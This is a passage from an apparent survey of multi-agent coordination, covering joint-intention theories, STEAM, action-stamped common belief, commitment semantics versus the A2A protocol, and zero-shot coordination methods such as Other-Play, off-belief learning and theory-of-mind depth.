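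The two theories differ on what an agent owes its partners when it leaves. Levesque and colleagues require it to tell them. In a SharedPlan, Kate will normally tell Dan if her appetiser fails, because she still intends that the dinner happen and telling him may help. If she gives up on the dinner, whether she tells him depends on her other intentions, such as wanting him to cook with her again. Grosz and Kraus present this as flexibility for the designer. For software agents that may never meet again, the fixed requirement seems safer, since an agent with no interest in future cooperation would otherwise have no reason to tell its partners it had left.

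SharedPlans require a limited form of model alignment. The group must agree on which actions make up the task, but only the agents who carry out a part need to know how to do that part. This is close to the "local alignment" that Jain and Khurana propose for human-AI teams.

### STEAM

Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, implemented these theories in software. Tambe had earlier helped build simulated helicopter pilots for military training, which coordinated using hand-written plans. In exercises in 1995 and 1996, the teams broke down in unanticipated ways. One commander ended an engagement and flew home, leaving the company at the battle position. In another case, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. The developers first added a special plan for each failure, but new failures kept appearing.

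STEAM instead gave every pilot the same general rules of teamwork. The agents didn't prove theorems about belief, because Tambe used the theories as a specification for the design. Each agent had to store:

- team plans, labelled with the team or subteam that carries them out and with conditions for starting and ending
- a "team state", which is the agent's own copy of what it takes the team to believe mutually, kept apart from its private beliefs
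- the roles in each team plan, and whether the plan needs every role, needs only one of them, or makes one role depend on another
- which facts a later task will need, so that scouts report the enemy's position as well as the end of their scouting.

To start a team plan, the leader broadcasts its commitment, the others broadcast theirs in turn, and the plan begins once everyone has replied. Members who would have preferred a different plan follow the leader's choice. Before ending a plan, an agent must update the team state. For example, a pilot who spots tanks on the way home tells the others to abandon the flight plan and gives the tanks' position so that the whole company can evade them. If a scout crashes, the others infer from the role rules that the scouting can't succeed, and look for a substitute or return to base.

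In STEAM, "mutual belief" is an entry that each agent keeps in its own memory, and agents generally assume that broadcasts arrive. The leader repeats its opening message if a teammate doesn't answer, but Tambe left the general problem of unreliable channels for later work.

Announcing the start and end of every plan would take too many messages, so STEAM weighs the cost. Let B be the team's benefit from ending a plan together, τ the probability that some teammates don't yet know the plan is over, C_mt the cost of the resulting confusion, and C_c the cost of a message. Silence is then worth B − τC_mt and a message B − C_c, so an agent sends the message only if

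τC_mt > C_c

In good visibility, pilots don't announce that they have reached a waypoint, because the others can probably see this and a mix-up would do little harm. They do announce enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen them too, because a mix-up would be very harmful. STEAM rated the likelihood that others already know and the harm of a mix-up only as low, medium or high.

STEAM had 283 rules. All of them worked unchanged in a second helicopter task, escorting troop transports. In simulated robot soccer, where the players were poor at noticing failures such as a missed pass, 38 per cent of the rules carried over. The helicopter teams took part in about ten exercises, and the human pilots who set the missions rated them favourably.

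Tambe also compared three teams of four pilots on the attack mission under six conditions, including poor visibility and a higher penalty for sending messages. The team that weighed whether each message was worth sending completed the mission every time. A team that always communicated did too, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and its simulation could not run in real time with more than six pilots. A team that sent only the most critical messages failed. Under normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position.

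On the transport mission, the near-silent team succeeded with just one or two messages. When Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports reached the meeting point late, that team no longer behaved properly, while the cost-weighing team still did. This suggests that agents with compatible plans can manage with few up-to-date shared beliefs until something unexpected happens. But this comparison was about how much to communicate. Tambe says STEAM avoided almost all of the earlier breakdowns, but didn't measure it against the hand-written system in the same way.

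### Joint behaviour without common belief

These theories all rely on mutual belief, also called common belief. It can be very hard to achieve in real systems, because it often requires either perfectly synchronous messages or a guaranteed limit on message delays together with perfectly synchronised clocks. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* that agents can act together without it.

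In their first example, General Y finds an enemy camp in a valley but is too weak to attack alone. She knows that General Z will arrive at noon the next day, after she has to leave. Following her training, she sets traps to delay the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, she receives a false report that Z has been captured and concludes that the enemy will escape. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping.

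The generals clearly won together, yet they never had a common belief about the plan, because before noon Z didn't know there was an enemy, and from 11:30 Y thought Z would never come. But each had the right beliefs when acting. When Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack. When Z attacked, he believed that Y had set the traps, that she had expected him to attack, and so on without end.

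Friedenberg and Halpern call this action-stamped common belief. For a group G and a statement ψ, Eᵃψ means that every member of G believes ψ whenever that member is acting for the group. Action-stamped common belief in ψ means that Eᵃψ is true, EᵃEᵃψ is true, and so on. Members' beliefs at other times don't matter. An agent can act more than once, as Y does in a second version of the story, where she sets traps in two places.

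Friedenberg and Halpern propose that joint behaviour should require an agent to believe, whenever it acts for the group, that all members do their parts when they are supposed to. This requirement excludes the case of Jasper and Horace, who rob the same bank on the same day without knowing of each other. Each knows about only half of the security systems and disables that half, so by luck both get in. Friedenberg and Halpern prove that the requirement holds throughout a model if and only if the members have action-stamped common belief that everyone does their part.

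To prove this, suppose that in every course of events the model allows, whoever acts for the group believes that everyone does their part. Then in every situation Y considers possible while setting the traps, Z has this belief when he acts. So Y believes that Z will have it, and repeating the argument gives every further level of belief. The converse holds because the first level, Eᵃψ, is the property itself.

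Action-stamped common belief is therefore necessary and sufficient for this property, rather than for teamwork in general. As Friedenberg and Halpern point out, the proof works for any statement, not just the one about everyone doing their part. The property does not cover intentions, and it excludes agents who join in while doubting that their partners will. If all members have to act at the same moment, however, ordinary common belief is necessary. The convoy is close to that case because both drivers act throughout the trip.

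The difference could affect what a robot does. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine rescuers who enter a collapsed building and brace the roof so that a robot can remove it piece by piece. Bracing the roof makes it more dangerous to leave. They expect the robot within three hours, but it takes nearly eight. A robot that required common belief would refuse to start, because the rescuers might have given up on it by then, and everyone would have to wait a week for heavier machinery. One that required only action-stamped common belief would begin at once, because the rescuers had the required beliefs while they braced the roof.

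The same reasoning should apply to language-model agents that work in turns. If a coding agent finishes before a testing agent starts, the two may not need to stay in contact. A reliable note of what the first agent did and what it expected the second to do could be enough.

### Evidence from human teams

Psychologists have studied whether human teams perform better when their members think alike. Members have a shared mental model when they hold similar, organised knowledge of the task and the team. In transactive memory, members instead know different things but agree on who knows what.

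DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 231 correlations from 65 studies. Team cognition overall had a correlation of 0.38 with performance, compared with 0.32 for shared mental models and 0.44 for transactive memory. When Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) added newer studies, the order reversed, and performance was more strongly related to knowledge that team members had in common than to knowledge distributed among them. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, found an overall correlation of 0.35 across 107 studies, though it varied considerably between types of team.

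A correlation of 0.35 corresponds to about 12 per cent of the variation in performance, which is modest but useful. Teams that do well may stay together longer and come to think alike, so the correlation doesn't show that sharing a model causes success. The reviews also don't settle whether it is better for members to know the same things or to know who knows what.

Teammates can have similar models that are wrong, like the two robots that both attribute the heat to the lamp. Researchers can measure similarity by comparing teammates' models with each other, and accuracy by comparing each model with an expert's. Suppose a model consists of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about whether one thing affects another. If two teammates each get 90 right, they can disagree on at most 20 questions, which happens when none of their mistakes overlap, but if they agree on all 100, they could still both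 be wrong on every one.

Some of the apparent benefit of similar models may therefore come from accuracy, because people who have learned a task well tend to agree about it. Researchers have to measure both similarity and accuracy in the same teams to separate their effects.

It is unclear how far the correlations apply to teams of AI systems. They come from people who differed to begin with, whereas copies of one language model probably start with very similar mental models, including the same mistakes. Making the copies still more alike may add little. Knowing which copy has which information could matter more, since even identical copies read different files and receive different messages.

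## Coordinating through public commitments between opaque agents

The theories of joint action assume that someone can say what an agent believes and intends, which is reasonable when one designer wrote the whole team. But in the 1990s, researchers built the same concepts into languages for communication between agents whose designers did not know each other. This started a dispute over whether a message should get its meaning from the sender's state of mind or from public rules.

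### The case against defining messages by beliefs

KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came out of a US defence research programme in the late 1980s. It treated every agent as having a store of facts, so an agent that told another something was reporting on its own store. In the early 1990s France Télécom developed Arcol, which defined each message by the beliefs and intentions an agent must have before sending it. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, then modelled its draft standard on Arcol. Researchers call this approach mentalist semantics.

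In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody could test whether an agent followed such a standard. Suppose agent Avi sends agent Bob the message "inform(raining)". Under Arcol's rules, Avi may send this only if it believes that it is raining and that Bob doesn't believe so yet. An inspector could search Avi's program for a data structure called "beliefs" that contains "raining", but most practical agents have no such structure. Without that test, an agent complies if its designer says it does. Singh pointed out that a programmer could then meet the standard by inserting the comment "This program is correct".

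Singh argues in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that existing theories of belief and intention don't pick out a unique set of beliefs even for an agent whose construction is fully known, so access to its source code wouldn't settle what it believes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves a similar ambiguity about goals. Singh's objection would be much weaker if tools for reading a model's internal activity could reliably establish what it believes.

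Arcol's rules also forbid some useful messages. Say Avi and Bob have agreed on a price, and Avi wants to close the deal by repeating it: "Okay, so the price is $5." Avi believes that Bob already knows the price, so Arcol doesn't allow the message, even though restating the terms is a normal way to conclude a negotiation. Arcol also requires agents to be sincere and helpful. Singh thought this suited Arcol's original purpose of letting a program talk to its user, but not electronic commerce, where agents can't assume that strangers are sincere.

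Developers seem to have found FIPA's definitions hard to use. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011) notes that JADE, a programming framework for agents, offered message types based on FIPA's but did not implement their definitions. A developer could label a message "inform" without any program checking whether the sending agent believed its content.

### Commitments

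Singh's alternative is based on conventions. A bidder who wins at Sotheby's owes the price whether or not they meant to pay, and pressing "submit" on a shopping site authorises the charge whatever the customer was thinking. Messages between agents could work the same way, by changing the agents' public commitments to each other.

Chopra and colleagues define a social commitment by a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a result. The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition comes true. For example, a merchant's offer creates

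C(merchant, customer, payment, delivery)

which means that the merchant owes the customer delivery if the customer pays. Agents create, delegate and cancel commitments through explicit messages. The debtor discharges a commitment by bringing about the result, and violates it if the condition comes true but the result doesn't follow in time.

Singh adds the group in which the agents interact. Singh calls the group's rules about commitments metacommitments. One such rule might let a debtor cancel a commitment only by replacing it with another.

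This gives "inform(raining)" a meaning that outsiders can partly check. By sending it, Avi commits itself to three claims: that it is raining, that it believes so, and that it is in a position to know. Bob can check the first by looking outside. Avi's belief stays private, although Avi may reveal that it is insincere by contradicting itself in another message. Singh accepts that agents in an open system can't safely tell whether another agent is sincere.

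An agent therefore keeps its commitment to the truth if it lies but happens to be right, and breaks it if it honestly reports a wrong reading from a faulty rain sensor. This is mostly fine for buying and selling, because a customer may lose as much from a mistake as from a lie, but it is less satisfactory for someone deciding whether to trust the agent again.

Designers of a market that needs sincerity can require observable behaviour instead. In one of Singh's examples, a seller must answer requests for quotes, quote the same price to everyone who asks within a set period, and honour a quote if the buyer replies in time. The buyer's cheque must not bounce. Anyone who collects the quotes can check that they are equal, although equal quotes don't prove that the seller is sincere.

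### Finding the violator

Suppose a factory's agent needs a new bearing for a machine and contacts a supplier's agent. Both belong to a market whose only metacommitment is that a supplier may cancel a paid order only by refunding the money before the delivery deadline. The market keeps this log.

| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Supplier offers a bearing for $40, with delivery within 24 hours of payment, if the factory pays by noon | Creates C₁: supplier owes factory the bearing if $40 arrives by noon |
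| Monday 09:30 | Factory accepts | Creates C₂: factory owes supplier $40 by noon |
| Monday 11:00 | Bank confirms that the factory has paid $40 | Discharges C₂ and makes C₁ unconditional, with a deadline of Tuesday 11:00 |
| Monday 16:00 | Supplier announces that it is cancelling the order | None, because there is no refund |
| Tuesday 11:00 | Log shows neither a delivery nor a refund | Supplier has violated C₁ |

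A third party can reach this verdict by applying the rules line by line, without knowing whether the supplier's agent lied about its stock, misread the order or lost track of it. If the two agents had formed a joint persistent goal, the third party would have to find out whether the supplier's agent still had that goal. If the log had shown the money arriving at 12:30, the supplier would not have been in breach. The condition of C₁ would have failed, and the factory would have breached C₂ by not paying by noon.

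The verdict depends on both sides accepting one log. Suppose the supplier withdraws its offer at 09:30, just as the factory accepts it, and the two messages cross. The factory's records show an acceptance followed by a withdrawal, so it concludes that the supplier is bound. The supplier's records show the withdrawal first, so it concludes that it owes nothing. The two disagree even though neither has lied. Amit Chopra, in Chopra and colleagues, describes this as a basic problem for real systems, where each agent sees different messages and no overall record exists, and reports having worked out commitment rules with Singh that avoid it. A third party could also solve the problem by keeping a log with one official order of events, but then everyone would have to trust that party.

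### Agent2Agent

Current practice has adopted Singh's view that outsiders shouldn't need to see inside an agent, but mostly without the commitments. The main example is Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google launched in April 2025. In August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains that MCP connects AI applications to tools and data, while A2A connects independent agents to each other.

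The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. Agents work together using the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, without having to share their thoughts, plans or tools. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, adds that an agent's partners don't see its memory or the model it runs on either.

IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives the example of a company whose inventory agent detects that a product is running low and notifies an internal ordering agent, which uses A2A to place an order with outside suppliers. Under version 1.0 of the protocol, the exchange would go roughly as follows.

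1. The ordering agent downloads the supplier's agent card from a fixed web address. The card is a file that gives the agent's name, skills and address, and explains how to authenticate.
2. It sends the supplier's agent a message, which can contain text, files or structured data.
3. The supplier's agent creates a task with its own identifier and reports the task's state as it changes, for example from "submitted" to "working". It can pause the task to ask for more information.
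4. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Any result, such as an order confirmation, comes back as an artifact, which the specification keeps separate from the messages about the work.

The supplier's agent may consult a stock database or call on other agents, but none of this appears in the exchange unless the agent discloses it.

This design exists partly because the agents come from different vendors. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes engineers in finance and supply chains who had to write new integration code for every pair of agents built on different frameworks. In one of its current examples, Huawei's phone assistant delegates sending messages and starting calls to WeChat, a Tencent app. The protocol's developers also want to protect intellectual property and improve security by letting agents keep their memory and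 internal logic private. Singh made a similar point in 1998, noting that testing agents on their messages alone would let companies keep trade secrets.

### What A2A leaves undefined

*Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, credits A2A with a semantic layer that enables "shared understanding and intent alignment". This seems overstated, because the specification's three layers are a data model, a set of operations and the technical means of carrying them out, and none of these establishes that two agents mean the same thing.

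*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that A2A standardises only the message envelope, not the meaning of its contents. For example, an agent that receives a request to book a flight to "New York" can parse the message, but its language model has to infer what the request means because the protocol cannot check that both agents interpret the place name and the booking task in the same way.

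In Chopra and colleagues, Singh argues that each community should define its own messages by the commitments they create, because no single standard can fix what messages mean for everyone. A "price quote", for example, reports the last trade in a stock market but is a firm offer in most shops. Under Singh's approach, airlines and travel agents could agree that "New York" in a booking request always comes with an airport code. This works when the agents belong to an established trade, but less well when they have never dealt with each other's kind of business.

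An A2A task is a little like a commitment, because one agent has asked for something and another has agreed to do it. But the rules mostly concern the order of events. For example, a client gets an error if it sends a message to a task that has already ended. Singh criticised older protocols for the same focus on order, arguing that they specified which message could follow which but not what the messages meant.

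In the bearing example, the supplier's agent could mark the task as "rejected" on Monday afternoon, after the factory had paid, and still comply with A2A. The specification allows an agent to reject a task at the start or later, once it has determined that it "can't or won't proceed". The supplier's agent also decides when to report a task as completed. Its card doesn't guarantee success, because the specification describes skills as things the agent is likely to succeed at.

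### What an architecture of commitments requires

Someone who wanted to enforce commitments between A2A agents would have to add several things.

| Requirement | Purpose | What A2A 1.0 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Shows who made a commitment | Authentication, and optional signatures on agent cards |
| Typed messages | Let software recognise an offer or a cancellation without interpreting free text | Defined task states, but no standard types for offers and promises |
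| Log | Shows what happened, and in what order | A task history, which may be incomplete |
| Monitor | Applies the rules to the log | Nothing in the core operations |
| Remedies | Give agents a reason to comply, and compensate the creditor | Nothing in the core operations |

The log is the weakest part of what A2A provides. The agent doing the work decides which messages to keep in the task history, so a supplier could leave out the one in which it promised delivery by Tuesday. The specification warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information, and an agent need not keep them all unless the parties separately agree that it must. A factory that might need to prove a breach should therefore keep its own copy or, better, have both agents sign each offer and acceptance.

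A2A allows extensions, which an agent can declare on its card as optional or required, so a community could add typed commitments without replacing the protocol. Payments may be the first area where such commitments matter. Google Cloud and PayPal are using A2A for shopping agents alongside the Agent Payments Protocol, which handles payment authorisation.

Remedies are harder to standardise because nobody can force an independent agent to keep its word. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti, who contributed to Chopra and colleagues, suggest that institutions use sanctions or publish an agent's reputation. A software agent's reputation probably has to belong to its provider, because the provider can easily shut down an agent with a bad record and start another under a new name. An agent card can name the provider, but that field is optional.

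### What commitments leave out

By 2011 the academic dispute was largely over. The nine contributors to Chopra and colleagues disagreed about much else, but they all accepted that communication in open systems needs social rather than mentalist foundations, that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for such systems, and that commitments are an important part of the alternative. More recently, *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) similarly notes that many modern approaches define messages by their effect on a public record. However, *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) criticises current approaches for still specifying meaning only informally.

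The 2011 debate left open whether commitments are enough. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis doubted that commitments explain ordinary statements. Someone who puts meat in the oven for 90 minutes can say that it ought to be ready, but this "ought" means only that meat is normally ready by then, not that anyone has an obligation. Jones and Artikis also thought that some protocols need further concepts, such as the power to declare an auction open. Singh replied that there is a second kind of commitment, to the truth of a claim rather than to a future action.

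A more practical gap is that commitments cover only what somebody wrote down. If the supplier delivers a bearing on time but it is so poor that it fails within a week, the supplier has still kept C₁, which doesn't mention quality. It would also keep C₁ if it got the bearing by breaking into a competitor's ordering system. In Chopra and colleagues, Jamal Bentahar notes more generally that agents can resolve all their commitments through unauthorised actions, or by breaking rules to which they never committed. A market can reduce this problem by attaching standing commitments to each role, so that every supplier takes on the same basic duties when it joins. Bentahar proposes that protocols list what is forbidden, because that list is usually much shorter than the list of what is allowed. Both approaches still require someone to anticipate the bad outcome.

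A record of commitments also doesn't predict behaviour. Suppose two suppliers have each promised a factory a bearing by Tuesday, and both run out of stock. One will buy a bearing from a competitor at a loss to keep its promise, while the other will cancel and refund the money. Their commitments are identical, so the factory can't use them to decide whether to order a spare. Frank Dignum raised this objection in 2011, arguing that switching from beliefs to commitments just moves the problem elsewhere, because the relation between an agent's commitments and its behaviour is not well defined.

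Chopra replied that commitments record expectations and were never supposed to determine behaviour. An agent that fails to meet an expectation is non-compliant, but whether it meets one depends on its internal design, which is up to its owner. Any system of penalties first needs a way to establish that a breach took place. Singh agreed that the public meaning of messages should stay separate from private strategy, and blamed the troubles of KQML and FIPA on mixing the two. Dignum didn't fully accept this. He wrote that an agent should at least be aware of its commitments and have some preference for keeping them.

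Chopra's reply is convincing on interoperability. Two companies can trade for years, relying on contracts, payment records and courts, without either knowing how the other makes decisions. But this arrangement works best when the creditor can wait for a breach and then collect compensation. A $40 refund makes up for a bearing that never arrived, but not for a machine that seized up in the meantime. The factory would have been better off knowing on Monday which kind of supplier it was dealing with.

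## Inferring a partner's goals and way of reasoning

An opaque agent's partners can still try to infer its goals and beliefs from its messages and actions. An agent that models its partner well can predict the partner's next action and choose its own to fit, without exchanging messages or keeping a record of commitments. This is difficult because the partner may be modelling the agent at the same time.

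### Private conventions

The usual way to train a cooperative team is self-play, in which the agents practise only with each other. Self-play produces strong teams, but their members often develop conventions that no one outside the team has learned.

Researchers have studied how agents infer a partner's goals and reasoning mostly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colour or rank. They try to build five stacks, one for each colour, for a maximum score of 25. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private convention, in which hinting "blue" tells the partner to play its leftmost card. A partner from another training run would learn only which of its cards are blue.

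In cross-play, researchers train several teams separately, swap their members and compare the average score of the mixed pairs with that of the original pairs. A large gap means that the agents rely on conventions from their own training.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together agree on one of the nine better levers and score 1. Agents from different training runs have probably settled on different levers, so they match only about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one they can both single out without having met.

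### Other-Play and off-belief learning

Other-Play makes agents choose that lever by changing the training objective. In self-play, the agents maximise their joint return J(π¹, π²). In Other-Play, they maximise

E_φ[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine identical levers, so an agent can't learn to rely on its partner choosing any particular one of them. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours, and "blue" can no longer have a private meaning that "red" doesn't have. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained this way scored higher with independently trained partners than self-play agents did.

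The method needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it removes only conventions that break them. For example, agents could still adopt the rule that a hint of any colour marks a card as safe to play, because the rule treats all colours alike.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, target the way agents interpret each other's actions. Their method starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, and trains a new policy π₁. When an agent works out what the current situation is, it assumes that everyone has followed π₀ so far. When it plans ahead, it assumes that everyone will follow π₁ from now on. The value of a position, given agent i's observations τⁱ, is therefore

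V(τⁱ) = E[ V^π₁(τ) ], with τ drawn from the beliefs that π₀ implies

If a partner hints that a card is green, the agent treats the hint as if a random player had given it. It learns that the card is green but doesn't infer that the partner wants it played. The agent still has a reason to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them. If it also expected future play to be random, it would have no reason to hint.

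Because π₀ fixes how agents interpret the past, one can calculate a unique best policy backwards from the last move. The theorem requires agents to choose among actions with a small amount of randomness, which also settles ties. Two teams that start from the same π₀ should therefore arrive at the same π₁ without any contact, apart from errors in training. In Hanabi, π₁ scored 20.92 in self-play, which shows how well players can do without conventions. Repeating the procedure starting from π₁ produces agents that read some intent into a hint, and these did even better with unfamiliar partners.

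Later work has made fewer assumptions about the game. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) trained a series of policies, each of which learns to play well with the one before it. When all the levels were trained at once, the agents got competitive results with unfamiliar partners without being given the game's symmetries. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents learn a broader set of equivalences. They scored 23.59 in Hanabi when one partner's policy was changed by a randomly chosen learned relabelling, though this is an easier test than playing with a separately trained agent.

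Researchers had usually tested such methods by running one program several times with different random numbers, but real partners would be written by different programmers. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) made 22 versions of Other-Play with different network designs and training settings, and kept the 11 that learned to play competently. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from another run of the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different version. The similar scores are encouraging, but one research group wrote all the versions and tested only one algorithm in one game.

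These agents exchange nothing while they play, but their designers have agreed on a training method. As Wolski and colleagues point out, pairing agents trained by different methods is a separate problem. Companies that can't agree on a training method will need agents that learn about a partner from its behaviour.

### Inferring a goal from actions

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this setting, a person and a robot share a reward that depends on a goal only the person knows. The robot infers the goal from what the person does and helps to achieve it. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the learner only observes, and the person acts as if alone. In the cooperative setting, both take part, so the person has a reason to make the goal easy to recognise.

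The same calculation works when both parties are AI systems. Suppose a lead robot knows whether today's job is to repair the press or the pump, and its helper initially gives each a probability of 0.5. The helper then updates its belief using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The lead robot first picks up a large wrench. The helper expects this with probability 0.8 if the job is the press and 0.3 if it is the pump. The helper's probability that the job is the press therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73. Then the lead robot turns left, which the helper expects with probability 0.9 for the press and 0.2 for the pump.

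Fetching parts for the press is worth 10 if that is the job and costs 30 if it isn't, while waiting is worth 0.

| What the helper has seen | Probability of the press | Value of fetching press parts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | −10.0 |
| Large wrench | 0.73 | −0.9 |
| Large wrench, then left turn | 0.92 | 6.9 |

The helper should wait until it has seen both actions. But the lead robot could save it time by starting with a more distinctive action, such as switching off the press. If the lead robot would do this with probability 0.5 when the press is the job and 0.01 when the pump is, this one action raises the helper's belief that the press is the job to 0.98, and fetching the parts is worth 9.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the best joint solution can include this kind of teaching, even when the action would be less efficient for somebody working alone.

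As with the reward ambiguity described earlier, the result depends on the helper's assumptions about how the lead robot chooses its actions. If the lead robot takes the large wrench to every job, seeing it take the wrench should leave the probability at 0.5. The helper also can't infer a goal it never considered. If the real job is the conveyor belt, the helper's probabilities for the press and the pump will still add up to 1.

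A partner may also have different beliefs from the agent's. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from what it thinks its partner believes. It can predict that a partner will look for an object where the partner last saw it, even if the agent knows that someone has moved it. When planning, the agent first works out what its partner will probably do given the partner's beliefs, and then chooses its own action.

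Pitliya and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three grid where two agents had to swap corners. Without partner models, both headed through the central square, collided and got stuck permanently. When one agent had a partner model, it expected the other to take the centre and went round. In a second task, both agents knew of one apple, and the agent with the partner model searched elsewhere instead of competing for it. These demonstrations are small, and only one agent in each pair modelled the other. If both had, they might both have avoided the centre and the known apple.

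### How many levels deep to reason

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied what happens when both agents model each other. They classify agents by theory-of-mind order, which is how many levels deep an agent reasons about its partner's reasoning:

- An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and chooses the action that looks best in the current state.
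- An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, predicts the partner's action on that basis and chooses the best response.
- An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1, and so predicts what an order-1 partner would do if it took the agent itself to be order 0.

For any order k above 0, the agent's choice in state s is

a = argmax Q(s, â, a), with â = π⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(s)

where â is the predicted action of the partner and Q is the value of the two actions together.

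Their simplest test is a game of 15 rounds in which two agents choose A or B at the same time. Each gets 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option. In the version with one round of memory, each agent sees only what its partner chose last time. Every game starts with the agents uncoordinated, since otherwise about half of the pairs would coordinate by luck and stay coordinated.

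Suppose both have just chosen A. The three orders then reason as follows.

| Order | Prediction of the partner's next choice | Own choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; takes the partner's last choice, A, as given | B |
| 1 | The partner is order 0 and will switch to B | A |
| 2 | The partner is order 1 and will stay with A | B |

Two order-0 agents both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and never score. Two order-1 agents each wait for the other to switch, so neither does. But when an order-0 agent plays with an order-1 agent, one switches while the other stays, and they score in every round for a total of 75. An order-2 agent also succeeds with an order-1 partner, because it predicts correctly.

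Equal depth fails because each agent's model of the other is wrong. An order-1 agent expects an order-0 partner, so it mispredicts another order-1 agent. At adjacent depths, the deeper agent predicts its partner correctly. The partner's own model may be wrong, but this does no harm because the deeper agent has already allowed for it. Compatible reasoning is therefore different from identical reasoning. The same pattern holds in games that reward matching choices. If the agents started on different options, two order-0 agents would keep switching options and two order-1 agents would both keep their original choices, so neither pair would match.

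A difference in reasoning depth affects coordination only through the actions it produces. Order-0 and order-2 agents make the same choice in this game, so they fail to coordinate with each other. By the same reasoning, an order-3 agent would stay with A and coordinate perfectly with an order-0 partner, although neither would model the other correctly.

### Results in five settings

Mu and colleagues built their agents on the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which first predicted the partner's action and then chose its own. The agents could not send each other messages. Besides the one-round-memory game, the settings were:

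- the same game, except that each agent saw how often its partner had chosen A and B so far
- an open grid, where each agent had to reach its own target without blocking the other
- a narrower grid, where one agent had to step away from its target to let the other pass
- the video game Overcooked, where two cooks had to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it.

The table gives averages over 30 runs. Scores for the matrix games are points out of 75, so higher is better. Scores for the other tasks are the number of steps taken, so lower is better. A failed run counts as the maximum number of steps, which is 100 for Overcooked and 30 for the rest.

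| Orders of the two players | One-round memory | Longer memory | Open grid | Narrow grid | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16.0 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| 2 and 0 | 0 | 22.0 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 0 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.8 |
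| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |
| 2 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 51.0 |

With one round of memory, every mismatched pair scored 0 and every adjacent pair scored 75. Results in the other settings were nearly as clear-cut. In the longer-memory game, some mismatched pairs alternated between A and B until their records showed both options about equally often, and then a random difference between the agents' choices sometimes broke the deadlock.

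These tasks are unusually hard for agents that think alike. Mu and colleagues made the Overcooked kitchen fully symmetrical, so nothing in the layout suggested who should go first. Most workplaces offer a cue of this kind, and agents that can talk could decide the order with one message. The results apply best to agents that have to act at the same moment and can't communicate or rely on an agreed rule.

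### An agent that adapts its depth

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's order during play. It runs three simulated partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and treats each as an expert whose predictions it can check. In every round, the agent:

1. asks each simulated partner what it would do
2. picks one of these answers as its prediction, based on how accurate each simulated partner has been
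3. chooses the action that fits the prediction
4. sees what the real partner did and updates the three records.

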